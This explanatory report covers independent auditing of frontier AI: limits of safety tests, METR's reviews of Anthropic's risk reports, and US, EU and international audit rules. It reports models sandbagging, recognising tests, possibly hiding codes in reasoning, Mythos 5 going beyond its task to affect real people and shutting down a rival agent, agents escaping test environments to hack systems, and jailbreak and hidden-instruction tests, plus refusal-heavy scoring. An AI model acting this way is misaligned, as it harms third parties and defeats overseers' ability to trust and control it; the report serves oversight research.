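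Small design choices also affect test results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, which summarises advice that Anthropic published in November 2026, reports that results can depend on whether a question is multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged. Counting refusals can reward the wrong behaviour, since a model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score even though it failed people who needed help. A test with only one message will miss users who work up to a harmful request over several. Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts, which would show an assessor how many failures the grader misses.

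The tested system may also differ from the one people use. In the UK AISI test where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It went beyond that task in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations.

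The 21% rate comes from 43 runs of this test, which are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35% under the same conditions. It does not show that 21% of customers' sessions would go the same way. The result is most relevant to people who use the model with fewer safeguards, who may include the developer's own staff.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. It could also do badly on purpose so that its developer underestimates its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

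Anthropic argued in 2025 that its extensive training for reliability would make sandbagging very difficult for a model, and that sandbagging would rarely help a misaligned model anyway. METR found too little evidence for the first claim, because the training might have rewarded reliability only on short tasks. It disagreed with the second, because a misaligned model might hide its abilities until it had a better opportunity. METR mostly accepted that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning about a complicated plan, but thought the model might recognize a test without writing anything about it, since that takes very little reasoning.

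With Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to reduce the problem by generating new scenarios for every run. It also set honeypots, which are situations that would tempt a misaligned model. In some of them, the model monitored another copy of itself and could overlook that copy's bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but the samples were small and an older model, Opus 4.5, did most of the grading. METR expected models to recognise that such scenarios were artificial and objected that Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected their behaviour. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment. METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain".

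Anthropic checked separately for sandbagging by having an AI grader look for underperformance or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests included partly trained versions of the model. Even if the grader found no sandbagging, the same 0.3% limit as before would apply, and only to sandbagging that the grader could recognise in the text.

Mowshowitz objects that this check depends on a model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning. He says Anthropic assumes that a sandbagging model would probably give itself away at least once. That assumption seems fair for a clumsy model, but it becomes less plausible as models improve.

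A related worry is that the visible reasoning might contain a hidden code. Anthropic trained a model on paraphrased versions of the reasoning and found no loss of performance, which suggests that the exact wording carried nothing important. But the test used mathematics competition problems, and Mowshowitz points out that these give a model no reason to hide anything.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about this. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

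Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In all four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records, Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access. A model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is at stake could do real damage if it makes this mistake. Assessors should therefore also check how a model acts when it wrongly believes it is being tested.

Comparing tests with records of real use is probably the best way for now to detect whether a model recognises when it is being tested. If a model cheats in 2% of ordinary work sessions but never in hundreds of tests built to look like them, a likely explanation is that it recognises the tests. But the comparison works only for misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in the records and obvious enough for someone to notice.

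### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR faced all these problems in the five reviews it published between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | Evidence METR used | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal documents, test data, written answers, interviews | Agreed that the risk was low |
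| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions, some of METR's own tests | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
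| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in the models of July 2026 is low | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Probably agreed, but found the case far from adequate |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research by the same models is low | Private version of the report and extensive company data | Agreed, but thought an early warning threshold might have been crossed |

METR kept agreeing that the risk was low over this period, but it became less satisfied with the arguments. In the 2025 pilot it agreed with Anthropic on all nine routes to disaster but still had three significant objections. An earlier draft had six, and the number fell partly because Anthropic fixed problems that METR had raised. The main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR thought this unlikely, based on experience with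 earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

By March, METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic on three of the eight routes Anthropic then considered: subtle underperformance on safety research, poisoned training data, and sabotage of decisions in major governments. METR had seen Opus 4.6 cheat and misbehave in other ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more to find. It also thought the report contained very little evidence of limits on what the model could do on its own.

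The May review was the harshest of the first three. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

In August Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Japanese trade site ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, links the change partly to the behaviour of Mythos 5 under extreme test conditions. In one experiment, several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

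METR reviewed the new argument in October. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

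### How the risk can be low when the argument is weak

These judgements are compatible because a catastrophe of this kind needs a model that has dangerous aims and is also able to carry them out:

chance of catastrophe = chance of dangerous aims × chance of success with those aims

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence cannot rule out a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims. If a model with such aims had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be one in 50,000. An assessor could reasonably call that low and still say that the developer was far from ruling out misalignment. But if the next model, given such aims, had a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would rise to one in 500, even though the evidence about aims had not changed.

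METR's agreement therefore depends heavily on knowing what the models cannot do, and this is getting harder to measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Because the upper limit is more than six times the lower one, the estimate is not much use for showing that a model falls short of some dangerous ability.

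Anthropic's own argument has a similar weak point. The company thinks severe, widespread misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but that if it has, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Better alignment tests would help more than another review of the same evidence, because METR's reason for agreeing will gradually disappear as the models become more capable.

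### Whether to audit before the tests are ready

Some people doubt that anyone should publish verdicts based on such immature methods. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because most of what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too imprecise to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them.

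METR's current proposals to developers already look more like this. METR wants to study companies' internal incidents, whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, and whether a developer's agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

Other critics think that better science would not be enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company cannot revoke. Gyges also argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check could help Anthropic avoid oversight. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not show that its findings are wrong, and several of those findings were unwelcome to Anthropic.

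The case for auditing now is that it has already found mistakes. METR's questions led Anthropic to improve its 2025 report before publication, and a request for transcripts led to the discovery of a break-in that the company had missed. Neither result required a perfect test of alignment. The reviews have been much better at finding faults in an argument than at establishing how much risk remains.

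The verdicts can still give false reassurance. Anthropic could truthfully say that METR agreed in October 2025, and again a year later, that the risk was low, without mentioning that METR trusted the argument much less the second time. METR reduces this danger in its longer reviews by separately rating the evidence, the reasoning and its agreement with the conclusion. Including the main reason in the verdict would also help, for example "low, because these models cannot yet carry out a long attack without getting caught". Readers would then know that the verdict no longer applies once a model can do this.

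## Dividing authority between companies, private verifiers and regulators

METR could tell the public that Anthropic's argument about misalignment was weak, but it could not order the company to run better tests or delay a model. Someone else has to hold that power, and someone has to decide whether an assessment happens, who carries it out and who reads the full report. A voluntary agreement leaves nearly all of this authority with the company. Other designs give part of it to state-recognised private verifiers or to a regulator.

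| | Voluntary: White House Accord | Recognised verifiers: California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Regulator: EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an assessment | The developer | The developer, unless some other law requires an audit | The developer before a release; the European Commission if it doubts compliance or suspects a serious risk |
| Who picks the assessor | The Accord does not say, so in practice the developer | The developer, from a state register once registration becomes compulsory | The developer for its own assessments; the Commission for the Commission's |
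| Who sees the full report | A committee of the developer's board | The developer | The developer and the AI Office |
| Who can order a change | The developer's board | Nobody, under these two laws | The Commission |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

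- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

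The board committee is probably the most useful part, because it gives an assessor someone to report to other than the managers who want to launch a model. But its members still answer to the company. The external auditor checks only whether the company's controls are working, and controls can work as designed and still be too weak for the model.

The Accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

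AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile opinion piece, notes that the 308-word text sets no deadlines and argues that it calls only for what every signatory already does. That argument may go too far, because the second layer could mean new work for some of the companies in SaferAI's 2025 study, most of which scored zero on internal audit.

The main argument for an agreement like the Accord is its speed. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and the Accord covered six companies at once, including xAI, which was not one of the four companies in METR's pilot. OpenAI cited the Accord seven weeks later when it announced its agreements with outside assessors, though by then it also faced pressure from a California lawsuit.

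The text is at least public, so outsiders can notice if a signatory never names an auditor. They can't spot similar lapses under the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models, which MLex (2026) traces to a June executive order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August that was supposed to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models.

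### California's registered auditors

California's two new laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate assessors rather than developers. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

AB 1405 creates the register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor describes its services, certifications and operating procedures, and lists the laws it audits against. It must then keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to the legal summary in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

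The independence rules are fairly strict:

- An auditor cannot take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.
- It cannot evaluate its own earlier work.
- It cannot seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit.
- It cannot assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months.

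If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Members of the public can report misconduct, but few will see enough of an audit to recognise it.

An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework should count, because SB 53 requires developers to follow theirs. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports might not, because METR examines whether the company's reasoning supports its conclusion. Some of the most important assessments of frontier AI may therefore fall outside the independence rules.

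### SB 813 and voluntary designation

Under SB 813, a registered auditor can apply for the higher status of independent verification organization, which the state gives to auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Government Operations Agency will consider their technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest and whether they are free from control by the companies they assess. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending a verifier, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

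A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out the most direct kind of bribe, but the company can still choose its verifier, as plants did under Gujarat's old scheme.

The state will not set a safety standard for AI models under this law. A June draft would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding best-practice standards. *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of that draft, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and every other field. The final law drops the commission. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and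 will publish criteria for the verifiers. Two designated verifiers could therefore measure the same model against different benchmarks.

The law also explicitly says that developers don't have to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to operate in California. An earlier bill, SB 53, would at first have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but the final version did not. California does now require independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, under SB 1119, which Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* summarises. A developer could therefore need an audit of its chatbot's safety for children without needing one of whether its newest model could help someone attack a power grid.

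Companies get one incentive to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a company's AI agent damages a hospital's computer network. The company could tell the court that a verifier had audited its controls. The hospital could reply that the audit never covered agents with network access, and the court would weigh both points. Mondaq's summary says an audit can help mitigate liability, but a narrow or careless one may not help much. This is a reasonable compromise, because full immunity for audited companies would have given them a strong reason to choose lenient verifiers.

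Under SB 813, each verifier reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to send them its audit findings.

Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) shows that Virginia enacted a framework for independent verification organizations in April. The California governor's office calls its state's framework the first in the nation, and California may well be the first state to regulate AI auditors generally.

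### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom told state agencies to carry them out faster. Summaries of the new deadlines differ, partly because the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to the duties only by section number.

| Duty | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and application process for verifiers (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
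| Set up what appears to be the register of auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Stop unregistered auditors from working (AB 1405) | From 1 January 2029 | No change |

The ban on unregistered auditors should still start in 2029, because a governor can speed up an agency's work but cannot change a statute. Auditors could register voluntarily for about 13 months before then.

The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four ideas: placing verifiers inside large developers, having the verifiers check the safety documents that developers file, requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on time and goes further than the order asked.

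The report would have the state set mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could also limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

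Under the proposal, officials with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk of losing control of a model, could order the developer to halt it. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. This power would work best on a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

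CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports another recommendation, that the state should consider having officials assign verifiers to developers so that companies no longer hire their own. This may matter more in ordinary years. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Material support can add to that pressure. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

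None of these recommendations is binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The proposal to assign verifiers deserves the most attention, because the report recommends only that the state consider it and developers have the most to lose from it.

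### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, a requirement that California left out. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, SB 315, under which annual audits begin in 2028.

According to the California committee's analysis, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Each report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, name the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can read the reports, while the public gets a summary.

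This settles who starts an assessment and improves access to the results, but the developer still picks the auditor. The audit also mainly checks compliance, much of it with a framework the developer wrote itself. Suppose the auditor finds that the developer's monitoring misses a third of its AI agents' forbidden actions. If the developer promised only "appropriate monitoring" in its framework, the auditor might have to report substantial compliance and mention the problem as a recommendation. If the state set a minimum standard, as California's report proposes, the auditor would have a firmer basis for finding the developer noncompliant.

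### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can investigate a company without its consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information. If these do not show whether a company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. An alert from its scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

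The Commission can then require the company to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, but it could lose much more if the Commission kept its model off the European market.

Routine assessment still depends on the developers. The Act lets a company test its own models, but companies that follow the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model already assessed. The second is for a company that starts looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. That company must then allow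 for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable because there are few assessors, but it rewards a company for offering terms that no good assessor would accept. The AI Office could prevent this by asking to see the offer. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

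The Commission may soon use its powers for the first time against the leading American developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

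Some lawyers told The Next Web that the AI Act may not cover this conduct, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could withdraw a finished product but could do little about an experimental model that attacks someone during a test. The Code calls for companies to manage risk throughout a model's life, but it can't extend the Act's scope. An early ruling on this question would be valuable even if neither company pays a fine.

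### Three bills and Amodei's plan

No American agency has comparable powers over frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would create such powers. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in how the regulator would use its power.

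Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding national safety standards. The regulator could still block a model, but a company might find it hard to predict what would lead to a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under an approval system, a slow regulator delays the company's release, whereas a slow regulator that can only block releases may let a dangerous model through.

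The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene most directly in the companies. Government evaluators would work inside them, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. The government could also require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but a model can drop out of the frontier category in a year.

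Private verifiers had a larger role in an earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June. A federal centre would have licensed verifiers and received their findings, and could have referred cases to the attorney general. Each large developer would have had to hire a verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. OpenAI proposed its own federal plan the same month. Khan (2026) describes the plan's central idea in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

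Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for progressively stronger oversight. In a June essay quoted in the California committee's analysis, he compared frontier models to airplanes and called for qualified third parties to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, adds proposals to place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one, though Amodei still opposes a general pause.

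The power over training would address a gap, since much of the recent harm came from models that were not on sale. It would also be the hardest power to use well, because a regulator can test a finished model, but before a training run it has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do. Most of the people qualified to make those forecasts work for the developer.

None of this is likely to become law in full soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but expects a presidential veto to be very hard to overcome. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Even if all of them voted to override a veto, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures with bipartisan support, such as whistleblower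 protection.

### What happened when other laws required audits

New York City's hiring-tool law shows how little a legal duty can achieve when the company controls each step. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool does badly can publish the figures and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

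The city's regulator, its consumer department, could have made up for some of this but did not check companies thoroughly. The state comptroller's 2025 review of 32 companies the department had already checked found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants have no way of knowing that software was involved. Frontier AI has the same problem, because people harmed by a model may never learn which company's model it was.

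The EU's Digital Services Act gives a better model. Its audit requirement applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission publishes a list of them, so it is clear who is covered. Each company pays for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

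The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The Commission receives the complete report. The public gets a version without confidential material within three months.

This arrangement forces a company to answer its auditor in writing, which none of the American laws requires as clearly. But the company still chooses the auditor, and the audits have not replaced the Commission's own investigations. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports came out. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with its blue check marks and for failings in its advertising records and in researchers' access to data. The audits may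 still have improved many things that never led to a case. Two years would be much too slow for frontier AI, because the model at issue would probably be obsolete before the decision.

The Digital Services Act's funding model is also worth copying. The largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. A similar fee for frontier developers could fund public inspectors without making their budget depend on a single company's goodwill.

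### The case for each kind of authority

Companies have a good claim to design their own controls, because they know their systems best and fixed technical rules would quickly go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies choose and disclose their practices and government bodies check their claims. The state does not yet have a routine way to check these claims.

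Business groups worry more about many governments filling this gap separately. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, objects to a fragmented set of rules. The concern is justified, since a developer could soon need an annual audit for Illinois, an auditor registered in California, and external evaluators for the EU, each with different definitions and report formats. Because so few assessors are available, every duplicated test also takes time they could have spent on a new one.

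Fragmented rules are a better argument for shared standards than for no audits. SB 813 already directs California's agency to accept work done for similar requirements where practicable, and to align its procedures with existing auditing standards. A single national law would be simpler still, but if Congress overrode the state laws with a weaker law, or with none, companies would also face less oversight.

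David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the whole approach. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The largest companies can pay assessors and lawyers and wait for months, while a new competitor may not be able to. They could also help write rules that describe what they already do. AI Central makes this objection to the Accord's suggestion that its measures might one day become law.

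When a company asks for regulation of its own industry, it is sensible to suspect that the rules would favor it over smaller competitors, but this concern applies more to some rules than to others. The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts most newcomers. A government power to block training would mostly affect the companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic. The concern is much stronger for an expensive licensing process or standards that only incumbents helped to write. Legislators can reduce the risk by tying duties to a model's capabilities and the company's size, and by giving smaller developers and outside researchers a say in the standards.

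People who distrust company-funded audits have two main alternatives. One is to keep private assessors but remove them from developers' control. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors, because companies now either test their own systems or choose the vendor that does. Others want the state to inspect developers directly, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. A public inspector does not need the developer's permission or its future business. Unlike most private verifiers, it can also see classified intelligence, for example about foreign governments trying to steal a model.

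A public inspector may instead face political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at the federal AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president might want a mild report to help American companies win a race with China, or a harsh one after quarrelling with a particular company. All three bills in Congress would put their regulator in the Commerce Department too. It would help to give the regulator's leaders fixed terms, require it to publish its findings, and let private assessors publish theirs without its approval.

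Dividing the work between regulators and private verifiers is safer than relying on either alone. The regulator should set the minimum standard, assign the verifier and receive the unredacted report, because a developer's influence does the most damage at those steps. Verifiers can do most of the testing because they can hire specialists more easily, and a small public team can repeat a sample of their work. The power to stop a model should belong to officials who answer to a court. California's November report comes close to this division, but if developers keep the right to choose their verifiers, officials may not learn of a danger in time to order a shutdown.

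## Sharing oversight between countries

A regulator has power only over developers that operate or sell in its territory, and most countries have no frontier developer. To find out what a foreign company is building, a government has to rely on another government or reach an agreement with one.

| Form of cooperation | What the countries do | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
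| Common reporting | Ask companies the same questions and publish the answers | A shared questionnaire and willing companies | Running since 2025 |
| Joint testing | Test the same models by agreed methods | Skilled staff, shared software, access to models | Three published exercises |
| Mutual recognition | Accept audits done under each other's rules | Similar standards and trust in each other's supervision of auditors | Some shared guidance on testing |
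| Shared inspections | Send inspectors from several countries into a company or data centre | A legal right of entry and protection for secrets | Still an idea for frontier AI |
| Verified treaty | Accept binding limits and check that the others keep to them | A count of AI chips and a reliable record of their use | Much of the technology is unproven |

Allies could adopt the options on this list in order as they come to trust each other. Rivals might skip mutual recognition, because a treaty between them would depend on what each could check for itself.

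### Common reporting under the Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports on how companies follow the code. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is a set of questions about the code's 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Companies that report all answer the same questions, so readers can compare them more easily than by reading their system cards.

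The OECD launched a second version in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). It is simpler for small companies, covers AI agents, and has different questions for developers and for firms that only use models. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, but only about 20 of them appeared in the OECD's list of reports by 19 November. The list had 35 reports for 2026, up from 25 in 2025.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere filed reports in 2026. Google probably did too. The list has one unnamed American entry in each year, and Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Google among the first year's filers. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are absent from the list, and the French developer Mistral had pledged a report but not filed one. The other filers include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Their reports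 may spread good habits but contribute little to the oversight of frontier AI.

The OECD does not check the reports, and it tells organisations to leave out anything confidential, so a foreign regulator learns nothing from them that the company would not tell the public. The OECD also warns that filing a report does not count as compliance with any other framework. Companies would have more reason to take part if several governments accepted the same report for their own purposes. Having an auditor confirm the answers would make the report easier to trust. Political support for the process may be fading. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it.

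### Joint testing by government institutes

Ten government bodies test AI together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in late 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

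In the first exercise, a pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge on two software platforms. They recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, to see how these affected the scores (Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*).

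The second exercise, in early 2025, examined whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

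In the third exercise, in July 2025, nine of the institutes tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two agents in nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to a hidden instruction, such as one to send a user's private data to a stranger. One agent passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%, whereas models in the previous exercise had passed up to 99% in some categories.

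The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the fall does not measure how much more dangerous agents are. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it. With only 156 tasks for each agent in each language, chance alone could move a 46% pass rate by about eight percentage points either way.

The findings about the tests themselves are more useful. Two other AI models graded the agents and disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language, usually because the AI graders were too lenient. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless.

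Britain led a separate set of hacking tests, in which faults in the test environment turned up in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. An assessor who missed such faults could understate a model's hacking ability.

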